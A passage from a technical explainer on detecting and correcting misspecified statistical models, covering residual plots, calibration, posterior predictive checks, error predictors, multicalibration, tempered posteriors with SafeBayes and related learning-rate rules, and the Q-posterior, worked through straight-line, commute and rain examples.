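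The low overlap suggests that many repeated errors are peculiar to one model, unlike the biases that reward models share. But the second model was much larger and probably makes fewer errors, so two models of equal size might overlap more. Size also seemed to matter more than using a different family of models. For one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model's own probe had an AUC of 0.825. The combined score had an AUC of 0.836 with a small Qwen model and 0.845 with a small Llama model, compared with 0.869 with a large Qwen model and 0.879 with a large Llama model. Part of the benefit may come from the larger model's greater factual accuracy rather than its independence.

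Tan and colleagues did not establish why the errors repeat. They suggest that the cause is common misconceptions in the training text, or biases from later training on examples of good answers. A second model that learned from the same text is less likely to help with a misconception.

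## Checking the data at hand for a missing mechanism

Comparing models with data can sometimes reveal a mistake that they all make, which comparing them only with each other cannot do. In the earlier example, a straight line was fitted to points from the curve x², with inputs between 0 and 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1. An analyst can detect the curve with several routine checks, the simplest of which is a plot.

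### Residuals plotted against the inputs

A residual is an outcome minus the model's prediction for it. The curve lies 0.167 above the line at both ends of the range and 0.083 below it in the middle, so the residuals form a shallow U. If the relationship were straight, they would scatter around zero at every input. The residuals average −0.074 in the middle third and 0.037 in the outer thirds. With 100 points, this difference of 0.111 is about five times its standard error.

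The residuals are also too large overall. The model assumes a variance of 0.0100, but the mean squared gap between the line and the curve adds 0.0056, for a total of 0.0156. Under the model, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 0.01 × √(2/n), so the excess is about 4 standard errors with 100 points and 39 with 10,000.

If the analyst estimates the noise level instead of assuming it, the estimate absorbs the misfit, so the second warning disappears and only the U-shaped pattern remains.

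Some tests of uncertainty estimates would miss this mistake. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, forecast wind power with networks that estimate their own noise. Among other tests, they check whether epistemic variance shrinks as the training set grows. The straight line would pass this test, because its epistemic variance goes to zero while the misfit stays in the noise term.

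An analyst who sees the U can add an x² term and refit. With 100 points, the new coefficient is about 1, with a standard error of 0.13. The prediction at x = 2 moves from 1.83 to about 4, give or take 0.3. Statisticians call this comparison a sensitivity analysis. Jewson notes that formal versions are rare and that trying whatever alternatives come to mind is ad hoc.

A residual plot can only use recorded inputs. In the commute example, the analyst has no weather data, and a plot of the residuals against the date would probably show no trend. A histogram of the residuals would still show two clusters, 15 minutes on either side of zero. Neither plot would reveal Pagano's faulty detector, because the wrong signal strength fits the data perfectly.

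### Calibration on held-out data

The analyst can also set some data aside and count how often the model's intervals contain the held-out outcomes. With the noise fixed at 0.1, the 95% intervals contain about 88% of these outcomes, which shows a problem. With the fitted noise level, the intervals contain 95.2%, even though the line is wrong at almost every input.

Grouping the held-out points by input shows that coverage is about 98% near x = 0.25 but only 89% in the outermost tenth at each end, a difference the average hides. This difference takes more data to detect than the U shape in the residuals, because coverage counts only the misses and ignores their direction. Out of 100 held-out points, about 20 fall in the two end groups, where the model predicts one miss but 2.3 occur on average. With 1,000 points, the model predicts 10 misses there and 23 occur on average.

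Whether a calibration check reveals a missing mechanism also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. Commute forecasts can look well calibrated on weekdays, on weekends and in every month, yet still be badly wrong on wet days. Finding that error by grouping requires knowing which days were wet.

### Simulating data from the fitted model

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data that the fitted model generates:

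1. Draw a parameter value from the posterior.
2. Simulate a data set of the same size, at the same inputs.
3. Calculate a summary of the simulated data, such as the largest value.
4. Repeat many times and see where the real data's summary falls among the simulated ones.

Suppose the commute analyst fits a bell curve and estimates both its centre and its scatter. Sets of 100 trips simulated from this curve each contain about 26 trips of 30 to 40 minutes, while the real set contains none. This mismatch shows that the model is missing a mechanism, even though the analyst has never thought of rain.

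Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, so it cannot by itself show that all of them are wrong, which is the main reason to check a model outside Bayes' rule. If it rains on 500 of 1,000 days in the rainy town, the posterior settles on the candidate with a 60% chance of rain. But that candidate predicts 600 wet days with a standard deviation of 15.5, so the observed count is more than six standard deviations below the prediction.

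As a strict Bayesian might point out, the forecaster could have solved this problem by including every possible frequency of rain from the start. In an M-open problem, however, the analyst cannot write down the larger model. A predictive check doesn't require one, but it also doesn't give the probability that the model is wrong or identify a replacement.

One objection is that the check uses the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it. In the commute model with a flat prior, the simulated averages centre on the observed average, so about half of them exceed it whatever the data are, and a check of the average can never fail. The residual variance has the same problem if the analyst also fits the noise level. The analyst therefore has to check a summary that the fit does not adjust, such as the number of trips near 35 minutes or the difference between the middle and outer residuals.

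The analyst can avoid using the data twice by fitting the model to one half and testing it on the other, but the test then has less power. For the line with fitted noise and 100 points, the difference between the middle and outer residuals falls from 4.2 standard errors to about 3. Testing a model on the same data used to fit it generally makes the check too easy to pass, so a failure is strong evidence against the model but a pass gives it little support.

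Large data sets create the opposite problem, because almost any model fails a check once there are enough points. If the curve bent only a twentieth as much, an added x² term would still be 3.7 standard errors from zero with 10,000 points, even though the line would be off by at most about 0.008 between 0 and 1. The analyst needs to judge the size of a discrepancy as well as its statistical significance.

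### Comparing curvature with variation

Another check is White's information matrix test. The curvature H and the slope variance J from the sandwich covariance are equal in a correct model, so an analyst can estimate both from the data and see whether they differ.

With the noise fixed at 0.1, J is 1.56 times H for the line's height at x = 0.5 and 1.87 times H for its slope. With the fitted noise level, the ratio is exactly 1 for the height and 1.20 for the slope. The slope's ratio stays above 1 because the gap between line and curve is largest at the ends of the range, where points have the most influence on the slope.

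The comparison shows whether the posterior is too narrow for the pseudo-true line, but not whether that line is close to the curve. For example, the height passes perfectly despite an error of 0.083. The same ratios would also arise if the true relationship were straight, making the line correct, and the noise were suitably larger at the ends. A residual plot distinguishes these cases, because uneven noise around a correct line leaves residuals that average zero everywhere.

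The following table compares the checks on the straight line. Each entry is the typical distance, in standard errors, between the observed value and the model's prediction. For the coverage checks, the number of points is the number of held-out points.

| Check | Noise fixed, 100 points | Noise fitted, 100 points | Noise fitted, 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual variance | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
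| Overall coverage | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Coverage in the two end groups | 3.7 | 1.3 | 13 |
| J against H for the slope | 4.6 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Middle residuals against outer ones | 5.2 | 4.2 | 42 |
| Added x² term | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75 |

The x² term does best because it is exactly what the model lacks, but it would detect almost nothing if the missing pattern were a rapid wave.

### Training a model to predict the errors

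Instead of guessing the pattern, an analyst can train a second model to look for it. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, call their version direct epistemic uncertainty prediction. They record the main model's errors on data it did not train on, train an error predictor on those records, and subtract an estimate of the noise:

epistemic uncertainty at x = predicted squared error at x − noise variance at x

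With plenty of held-out data, the estimate for the straight line would be the squared gap between the line and the curve. This estimate includes the error that ensemble members share, which the disagreement between them leaves out.

If the noise variance is unknown, Lahlou and colleagues suggest estimating it from repeated measurements. When that is impossible, they use the whole predicted error as a cautious upper estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This estimate can still rank inputs by their epistemic uncertainty if the noise is similar everywhere.

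They tested the method by showing pictures of house numbers to a network trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, none of whose categories include house numbers. To prepare the error predictor for unfamiliar images, they repeatedly trained networks on some of the CIFAR-10 categories and recorded their errors on the others. The rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and error was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for a deep ensemble. The two methods were equally good at separating house numbers from ordinary photographs. In another test, which involved predicting how well pairs of cancer drugs work together, the ensemble consistently underestimated its errors, while the error predictor got their order of magnitude right.

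The improvement on images is modest, and the error predictor is a model that can also be wrong. The errors it is trained on must also resemble the errors it has to predict, so held-out points between 0 and 1 would not help the straight-line analyst estimate the error at x = 2.

### Why a predictable error is a correctable one

If a second model can predict where the first one fails, the first has left some information unused. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes.

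Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain every day. The barometer falls on half of all days. It rains on 90% of those days and on 50% of the others, so it rains on 70% of days overall and the forecasts are calibrated. The squared loss is (y − p)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If p were the true probability every day, the loss would average p(1 − p), or 0.21. Gollakota and colleagues use p(1 − p), the forecaster's estimate of their own loss, as the baseline that a loss predictor has to beat.

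A loss predictor that can read the barometer does beat it. The true average loss is 0.13 on falling-barometer days and 0.29 on the others. A line of algebra shows where the difference comes from:

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p)

The left side is the loss minus the self-estimate. For a given forecast, it is a fixed multiple of y − p, so anything that predicts one also predicts the other. On falling-barometer days, the loss averages 0.08 below the self-estimate. Dividing −0.08 by 1 − 2p = −0.4 gives an average y − p of 0.2, so the forecast should have been 0.9 instead of 0.7. Correcting the forecasts on both kinds of day lowers the average loss from 0.21 to 0.17.

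The forecaster's fault is a failure of multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as overall. Formally, the analyst chooses a collection of test functions c, with values between −1 and 1, that can depend on the inputs and the forecast. The multicalibration error is

largest absolute value, over all c, of the average of (y − p) · c

A test that equals 1 when the barometer is falling and −1 otherwise gives 0.2 here. Tests that depend only on the forecast measure ordinary calibration and give zero.

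Gollakota and colleagues define a loss predictor's advantage as the amount by which it reduces the mean squared error of the self-estimate. They prove that

½ × best advantage ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(best advantage)

The test functions in the middle come from the loss predictors, and the bound on the right allows a slightly larger collection of predictors than the one on the left. A loss predictor with a real advantage over the self-estimate therefore always identifies a group of inputs where the forecasts need correcting. If the forecasts pass every test in the collection, none of the corresponding loss predictors can beat the self-estimate.

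Squared loss has one blind spot, a forecast of 50%. That forecast loses exactly 0.25 whatever the outcome, so nobody can improve on the self-estimate of the loss, even if the forecast is badly wrong. The paper suggests using several losses with different blind spots.

Their experiments used data on credit defaults and bank marketing, with 13 and 15 subgroups. Loss predictors improved more on the main model's self-estimate when that model was worse calibrated in its worst subgroup. The improvement was almost nothing for logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the same result to classifiers that decline to answer difficult cases, and concludes that their success depends on how well they predict their own errors.

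For a numerical outcome like the straight line's, a predictable squared error could mean that either the mean or the noise level needs correcting, and the sign of the residuals helps to tell which. Either way, if the error can be predicted from the available inputs on data like the training data, the model could have corrected it. An error detector is therefore most useful as a guide to repairs, or when it uses information that the model lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that receives a network trained only on X-rays but also has the patient's history.

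### Several labels for the same input

A model can pass all these tests and still average over differences it cannot detect. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) describes a model that gives many X-rays a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly on each one. Or half the scans may clearly show that a cast is needed and the other half that it isn't, but the model cannot distinguish them. If each scan appears only once and has one label, the labels split evenly in both cases.

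A second, independent label for each scan settles the question. If the scans are ambiguous, the two labels disagree half the time. If they are clear, the labels always agree. In general, let q be the true probability of a positive label for a given scan. Among scans that receive the same forecast,

variance of q = P(both labels positive) − P(one label positive)²

The result is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the ambiguous scans and 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the clear ones. If the forecast is calibrated, this variance also equals the forecast's average squared distance from the truth.

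Repeated measurements also help the straight-line analyst. Two measurements at the same input have independent noise but the same gap between line and curve, so the product of their residuals equals the squared gap on average. With 100 inputs measured twice each, averaging these products gives an estimate of about 0.0056 for the mean squared gap, with a standard error of 0.0016. The analyst does not need to know the noise level.

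Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a network to predict both labels and let it see the first before it predicts the second. If the network already knows the true probabilities, the first label gives it nothing new. For an answer y, they calculate

P(first is y) × [P(second is y, given that the first is y) − P(first is y)]

They prove that if the predictions of pairs are calibrated, this quantity equals the average squared error of the single-label probabilities. The proof does not require the true distribution to be among the network's candidates.

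The method was tested on CIFAR-10 photographs that more than 50 people had labelled, which made it possible to measure the actual error. A harder version of the test added categories and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table gives the estimated and actual squared errors, summed over the categories.

| Method | Original: estimated | Original: actual | Harder: estimated | Harder: actual |
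|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Distance-aware network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its members' disagreement did not change. The estimates from pairs rose with the error, although those from the ordinary network were somewhat too low.

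These estimates depend on the network making calibrated predictions of pairs. For yes-or-no outcomes, Johnson and colleagues show how to correct a poorly calibrated estimate with held-out pairs. The resulting intervals contain the true probability for a stated share of inputs, whatever process produced the data. This guarantee holds on average over inputs, so it may fail for a particular group of them.

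Two labels per input are enough to estimate the variance of the true probabilities, but not their whole distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues extend the method to k labels per input and bound the remaining error, which for yes-or-no outcomes is at most 1/√k on their scale. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with this bound would take 100 labels per input.

Many outcomes happen only once. No one can rerun a patient's illness to get a second label. Where repeated labels are available, they must be independent, and they record how people label an image, which may differ from what it shows. If every doctor misreads the same kind of fracture, their labels agree and the estimated error is zero.

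## Widening the posterior with a learning rate

A failed check does not always lead to a better model, and an analyst may have to keep using one that they know is wrong. A common compromise is to give the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power w, the learning rate:

π_w(θ | y) ∝ π(θ) · p(y; θ)^w

Setting w = 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and setting w = 0 leaves the posterior equal to the prior. In the rainy town, 50 wet days out of 100 multiplied the odds in favour of the 60% candidate by 794. With w = 1/2, they multiply the odds by √794, or about 28. A forecaster whose prior favoured the 70% candidate by 99 to 1 would then still favour it by about 3.5 to 1.

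### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent may look arbitrary, but it appears naturally when Bayes' rule is written as an optimization problem. Suppose an analyst can choose any distribution q over the candidates. The analyst wants q to favour candidates with a low total loss L(θ) on the data, but also wants q to stay close to the prior. One way to balance these aims is to minimize

w · (average of L under q) + KL(q, prior)

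where the second term is the KL divergence of the prior from q. To find the minimum, define

q_w(θ) = π(θ) · exp(−w L(θ)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and substituting for the prior turns the quantity to minimize into

KL(q, q_w) − log Z

Z does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only if q equals q_w, so q_w is the best choice. If the loss is −log p(y; θ), q_w is the tempered posterior, and with w = 1 it is the ordinary posterior. Any other loss gives a generalized posterior.

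Pier Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker developed this view in *A general framework for updating belief distributions* (2016). In Wu and Martin's summary of their argument, the learning rate is needed because multiplying a loss by a constant does not change which candidate minimizes it. For example, squared errors in minutes are 3,600 times as large as the same errors in hours. Without w, the choice of unit would change the width of the posterior by a factor of 60. A likelihood has a natural scale only if it is correct.

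In large samples, the tempered posterior has covariance H⁻¹/(wn), so it is as wide as an ordinary posterior from wn observations, and its standard deviation is 1/√w times that of the ordinary posterior from all n. In the commute example, setting w to the squared ratio of assumed to real scatter, (5/15)² = 1/9, makes 100 trips count as about 11. This triples the width of the interval for the average trip and gives it the correct 95% coverage.

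### Easy points that ruin a regression

A learning rate can also improve predictions. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which ordinary Bayes predicts badly even though the true curve is among the candidates.

Each data point is generated by tossing a fair coin. On heads, the input is a random number between −1 and 1 and the outcome is noise centered on zero. On tails, the input and outcome are both zero. The true curve is therefore a flat line at zero, and about half the points lie exactly on it. The candidates are polynomials of every degree from 0 to 50, with normally distributed noise of unknown size. They are wrong only in that their noise has the same size at every input.

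With 100 points, the ordinary posterior gives more weight to needlessly complex polynomials than to simpler ones, and its average curve swings far from zero between the data. Ordinary Bayes did very well when the researchers deleted the easy points at zero, even though those points should help, or at least do no harm. Bayes also did well on all 100 points with a learning rate of about 0.4, which their SafeBayes algorithm chose from the data.

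Their main experiments replaced the polynomials with up to 50 separate inputs, of which only four affected the outcome. With fewer than 100 points, the squared prediction error of ordinary Bayes was about three times the lowest possible. It was also overconfident, predicting smaller errors than it made. It eventually recovered, but this took much more data with 100 available inputs than with 50. Extra inputs did no such harm when the noise was even. The researchers suspect that ordinary Bayes would never recover with infinitely many inputs, but their simulations cannot prove that.

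They call their wrong-model experiment "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. Points near zero instead of exactly at zero caused the same problems on a smaller scale. A different standard prior worked well in some tests but failed when the share of easy points increased. Three common non-Bayesian methods, cross-validation and two standard criteria for choosing a model, also had severe problems.

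### How a good average can hide bad candidates

As discussed earlier, a Bayesian forecast's total log-probability never falls far below that of the best candidate. This guarantee applies to the average of the candidates' forecasts, which may not resemble any single candidate. It is therefore compatible with the bad predictions here, even though a single candidate with nearly the best log-probability must also have nearly the smallest squared error.

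Suppose the noisy points have a variance of 0.05, as in the main experiments. The best single candidate is the flat line with a variance of 0.025 at every input, a compromise between the noisy points and the easy ones. Complex polynomials fit some of the noise, so their estimated variance is smaller. Their predictions are also similar at zero, where half the data lie, and differ elsewhere. Their average can therefore have a small variance at zero and a larger one at other inputs, which is impossible for any single candidate.

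Suppose the averaged forecast has a variance of 0.005 at zero and 0.025 elsewhere, and its curve has a mean squared error of 0.02 against the truth elsewhere. Compared with the flat line, the forecast gains 0.80 units of log-probability at each easy point and loses 0.40 at each noisy one. Its average score is 0.20 units per point higher, even though its curve is worse.

Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a forecast that gives the data a higher log-probability can also encode them in fewer bits. If the data really came from a candidate drawn from the prior, the averaged forecast would beat that candidate by K units or more with probability at most e^(−K). In one of their simulations, the averaged forecast led the best candidate by more than 30 units after about 90 data points. If the model's assumptions were true, the probability of such a lead would be less than one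 in ten trillion.

Hypercompression can occur only when the model does not already contain the averages of its candidates. Adding every such average would remove the problem, but for this regression that would mean letting the noise be a mixture of any number of bell curves, which the researchers consider impractical. They also point out that someone who cares only about log-probability should keep using ordinary Bayes, since the harm is to the estimated curve and the forecast of its squared error.

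### The SafeBayes algorithm

SafeBayes chooses w with a score that averaging cannot improve:

1. List some learning rates. The main experiments used 25 values from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each one, go through the data in order and compute the tempered posterior from the points seen so far.
3. Draw a candidate from this posterior and record the log-probability it loses on the next point, averaged over all possible draws.
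4. Add up these losses and choose the learning rate with the smallest total.

The order of operations in step 3 matters. Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to two coins, with heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Their averaged forecast is 0.5, which loses 0.693 on either outcome, while a coin drawn at random loses 0.714 on average. The difference, called the mixability gap, is zero if all the probable candidates make the same forecast. On average over new data, a randomly drawn candidate cannot do better than the best candidate, so a low score requires the posterior to put most of its probability on good candidates.

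Grünwald and van Ommen tried choosing w by how well the averaged forecasts predict the data, which is how a Bayesian might prefer to choose any unknown parameter. This selected values close to 1 and left the bad predictions in place. That is expected, because hypercompression improves the score of the averaged forecasts.

SafeBayes did far better than ordinary Bayes when the noise was uneven and usually only slightly worse when the model was correct. The theory is less complete. A 2012 theorem by Grünwald shows that the method finds the best candidate if no candidate gives any outcome more than a fixed multiple of the probability that another gives it, but bell curves violate this condition. The theorem also covers the average of all the posteriors computed along the way rather than the final posterior, although the experiments found little practical difference between the two.

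### Choosing w for different goals

Other rules are designed to give the posterior different properties. The commute example, with a nearly flat prior and many trips, shows how much the choice of property matters.

| Rule | Goal | w for the commute |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | Candidates drawn from the posterior predict well | 1 |
| Information matching | The data have as much influence as they would in a correct model | Close to 1 |
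| Bootstrap matching | The posterior is as wide as the spread of reweighted estimates | 1/9 |
| Coverage calibration | Intervals have their stated coverage | 1/9 |

SafeBayes leaves the learning rate w at 1 here. With a flat prior, the posterior has the same centre for every w, and a smaller w only spreads the candidates more widely around it. This makes their predictions worse, so SafeBayes keeps the narrow interval, which has 49% coverage.

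Information matching, by Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker, compares how much one observation is expected to change the prior in two situations. In one, the data come from the fitted model, and in the other, they come from the real source. Their measure of change is proportional to w², so they set

w = √(expected change under the model / expected change under the real data)

For the commute, the expected change depends on the noise variance plus the average squared distance between the prior's candidates and the pseudo-true average. This gives

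w = √((25 + V) / (225 + V))

where V is that squared distance. With a broad prior, V is much larger than either variance, so w is close to 1. Even a prior concentrated on the right average gives w = 1/3, which would widen the interval from ±1 to ±1.7 minutes when it needs to be ±3.

Bootstrap matching, by Simon Lyddon, Holmes and Walker, chooses the learning rate w so that the posterior has the same spread as the estimates an analyst would get by giving the observations random weights and refitting the model many times. In large samples, the sandwich covariance describes the spread of these estimates. With one parameter, matching it requires w = H/J, which is 1/9 for the commute.

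Coverage calibration, by Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin, adjusts w by trial:

1. Draw many resamples of the data and compute an interval from each with the current w.
2. Count how many intervals contain the estimate from the full data set.
3. Lower w if too few do, raise it if too many do, and repeat.

Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed a fifth approach in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2019). An ordinary posterior assumes that the model produced exactly the observed data. A coarsened posterior assumes only that the model produced data close to them. For a convenient definition of closeness, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

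w = α / (α + n)

where the analyst chooses α to express how inaccurate the model may be. The effective number of observations, wn, never exceeds α. If α is 100, then 100 observations count as 50 and a million count as almost 100. Unlike a posterior with a fixed w, this one stops narrowing. But the analyst needs some idea of the size of the model's error to choose α.

### How the rules performed

Wu and Martin compared four of these rules, but not coarsening, on simulated data. In a test like the commute example, bootstrap matching and coverage calibration stayed at 95% coverage no matter how wrong the assumed variance was. The other two rules fell well below 95% when the assumed variance was badly wrong.

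The next test was a linear regression with four coefficients and uneven noise. In the most extreme version, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 for the highest 5% of values of the first input, 0.01 for the lowest 5%, and 0.1 for the rest. Another test used a logistic curve, which had the wrong shape, to estimate the smallest improvement in a medical measurement at which patients are more likely than not to report feeling better. The table shows how often 95% regions contained the true values in the most extreme version of each test.

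| Rule | Uneven noise, n = 100 | Uneven noise, n = 400 | Wrong curve, n = 100 | Wrong curve, n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | 87% | 84% | 75% | 29% |
| Information matching | 80% | 81% | 73% | 23% |
| Bootstrap matching | 38% | 69% | 73% | 24% |
| Coverage calibration | 98% | 95% | 74% | 24% |

Coverage calibration did best with uneven noise, choosing an average w of about 0.5. Bootstrap matching, which had worked perfectly with one parameter, chose an average w of 2.45 with 100 points and made the region much too small. Coverage calibration was the only rule designed for the property being measured, and Martin helped develop it, so its success here is not surprising. Wu and Martin acknowledge that nobody has proved it gives the right coverage. In milder tests, all four rules performed similarly well, except that bootstrap matching also made the region too narrow in small samples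 with heavy-tailed noise.

No rule for choosing w worked when the curve was wrong, because the fitted threshold was in the wrong place and more patients narrowed the interval without moving it to the right value. Wu and Martin then replaced the logistic likelihood with a loss that counts the patients a threshold misclassifies. With 400 patients, the intervals from coverage calibration reached 96% coverage and were nearly three times as long as before. SafeBayes reached only 62% with the same loss, so the choice of w still mattered.

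The goal also affects how w changes as the data grow. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) simulated a regression that leaves out one relevant input. The missing input is unrelated to the others, so it acts as extra noise and raises the noise variance from the assumed 1 to 2. Correct intervals for the remaining coefficients need w = 1/2. But when they chose w by how well the averaged forecast predicted held-out points, w fell roughly in proportion to 1/n.

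A likely reason is that the forecast needs a total variance of 2 and the model supplies only 1. The rest has to come from disagreement among the candidates, which is proportional to 1/(wn), so wn must stay roughly constant to keep that disagreement near 1. The forecasts then have about the right width, but the intervals for the coefficients don't shrink as n grows.

### A predictive check that cannot choose w

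In 2024, Schyan Zafar and Geoff Nicholls proposed the simpler rule of using the smallest w that passes a posterior predictive check. Their check compares the log-likelihood of the real data with that of simulated data, and gave promising results in a model of how word meanings change. Le (2026) proved in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* that this check cannot be used to choose w in linear models with normally distributed noise and a flat prior.

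Suppose first that the analyst assumes a known noise variance. The check compares the real data's squared distance from the fitted line with each simulated data set's squared distance from the parameter that generated it. The first distance is the same for every w and the second depends only on the noise, so lowering w changes neither, although it makes the parameters vary more. In the commute example, the real squared distance is about 900 times the assumed variance and the simulated ones are about 100 times, so the model fails for every w, including the correct value of 1/9. If the analyst assumes too much noise, every w passes and the rule returns the smallest value on the list.

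Estimating the variance does not help, because the size of the real residuals then affects both sides of the comparison equally and cancels. For a standard uninformative prior, Le shows that the result depends only on w, the number of observations and the number of coefficients. An analyst could therefore calculate the chosen w before collecting any data, and it is usually the smallest value considered. In simulations with 80 points, this choice made 90% prediction intervals cover 97% to 99% of outcomes, at 1.5 to 1.9 times the width of those from ordinary Bayes.

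The proof does not depend on the simulations, but it covers only this check and these models. If the prior is informative, the result depends on the data. Le warns that this dependence may reflect a conflict between prior and data instead of a wrong likelihood. Other predictive checks can still show that a model is wrong, but knowing this alone does not determine the best w.

### One number for a whole covariance matrix

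Tempering divides the entire posterior covariance by w. To match the sandwich covariance, it would need

H⁻¹ / w = H⁻¹ J H⁻¹

which is the same as J = H/w. The slope variance J must therefore be a multiple of the curvature H, with the same ratio in every direction. With one parameter this is always possible, but with several it is a coincidence.

In the earlier examples, a bell curve with unknown centre and scatter gave the right interval for the average but the wrong one for the scatter. For the heavy-tailed data, setting w = 1/4 corrects the interval for the scatter but makes the interval for the average twice as wide as necessary. For the commutes of 20 or 50 minutes, correcting the interval for the scatter requires a w of about 100, which shrinks the interval for the average to a tenth of its correct width.

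This also limits what coverage calibration can achieve. In the regression with uneven noise, its 95% coverage applied to a joint region for all four coefficients. Such a region can have the correct coverage even when the interval for one coefficient is too narrow and the interval for another is too wide.

Ulrich Müller proposed a more direct solution in 2013, which replaces the posterior with a bell curve centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with the sandwich covariance H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n. In large samples, this corrects the spread in every direction. But a bell curve can describe a small-sample posterior poorly, especially near a boundary. For example, it may give some probability to negative values of a scatter that must be positive.

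Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, build the correction into the likelihood. For each candidate θ, they add up the slopes of log p(yᵢ; θ) over the observations. Call the total m(θ), and let W(θ) be the variance of the individual slopes in the data. At a good candidate, the slopes nearly cancel, so the researchers treat m(θ) as a draw from a bell curve with mean zero and variance nW(θ). They call the result the Q-posterior:

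prior × |W(θ)|^(−1/2) × exp(−m(θ)ᵀ W(θ)⁻¹ m(θ) / (2n))

To see why its width is right, consider candidates near the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂. There, m(θ) is approximately −nH(θ − θ̂) and W is approximately J. The exponent becomes

−n (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H J⁻¹ H (θ − θ̂) / 2

which belongs to a bell curve with covariance H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n, the sandwich covariance. There is no learning rate to choose. In the commute example, the assumed scatter of 5 minutes appears in both m and W and cancels, leaving the observed scatter of 15.

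In a simulated regression with 100 points and noise that grew with one input, ordinary Bayes's 95% intervals contained that input's coefficient only 69% of the time. Frazier and colleagues report coverage much closer to 95% for the Q-posterior. Their other case is harder to interpret, because they describe the noise model as correct, yet ordinary Bayes covered the coefficients only 84% to 85% of the time. With a correct model and an almost flat prior, coverage should have been about 95%. Intervals that assume half the real noise variance would have 83% coverage, so the supposedly correct model may have been wrong too. In that case, the Q-posterior covered the coefficients about 97% of the time, with almost four times the variance of the ordinary posterior.

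### Correct widths around the wrong answer

With all of these corrections, the posterior still concentrates on the same candidate. Raising the likelihood to a fixed power w below 1 multiplies every log-likelihood by w, which only slows the concentration. With w = 0.1, the forecaster in the rainy town needs ten times as many days to become equally sure of the 60% candidate. SafeBayes improved the regression with easy points because the true curve was already among the candidates, and the only problem was that the ordinary posterior had not concentrated on it in time.

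The example of a straight line fitted to the curve x² has no such candidate. With 10,000 points, the posterior standard deviation at x = 2 is 0.0053 and the error is 2.17. For an interval of two standard deviations to reach the true curve, the standard deviation must be 1.08, which is 205 times as large. This requires a learning rate of w = 1/205², or about 0.000024, which makes the 10,000 points count as about a quarter of one observation.

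At x = 0.5, where the error is 0.083, the same w gives an interval of ±0.41. A w of 0.00058 would be enough there but would make the interval at x = 2 far too narrow. The right w therefore depends on where the analyst wants to predict, and finding it for x = 2 requires knowing the error the interval is supposed to cover. It must also shrink as the data grow. With a million points and w still at 0.000024, the interval at x = 2 would be a tenth as wide and would miss the curve by a large margin.

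A learning rate this small creates other problems. Ray and colleagues show that the bell-curve approximation to a tempered posterior holds in general only if w is much larger than 1/n, which is 0.0001 here. For the posterior mean to behave like the maximum-likelihood estimate, w must also be much larger than 1/√n, or 0.01. An ordinary prior shifts the mean by an amount proportional to 1/(wn), and this shift must be small compared with the sampling error, which is proportional to 1/√n. The straight-line example avoids these problems only because its prior is flat. With any informative prior, the data would count as only a quarter of an observation, so the prior would determine most of the answer.

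The statistician David Freedman objected to sandwich corrections on similar grounds. He argued that if the model is badly wrong, a correct standard error measures the uncertainty in an estimate of the wrong parameter. The objection does not apply to someone who wants only the average commute. But it does apply at x = 2, where the sandwich standard deviation of 0.0072 is correct for the limiting line and almost irrelevant to the curve.

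### Why a larger w can predict better

*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), by Florian Wenzel and colleagues, reported that the neural networks it tested predicted better with w above 1, which narrows the posterior rather than widening it. Researchers call this a cold posterior because they describe 1/w as a temperature. In its usual form, both the likelihood and the prior are raised to the power w.

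One explanation is that the labels are more reliable than the likelihood assumes. Suppose three people label each image, each is right 80% of the time, and the data set keeps only images on which all three agree. If there are two possible labels, the labels that remain are right 98.5% of the time. Each one represents three agreeing votes, but an ordinary likelihood counts it as one, so w = 3 would count all three. An analyst who assumes a scatter of 30 minutes for the commute makes a similar mistake and needs w = 4 to correct it.

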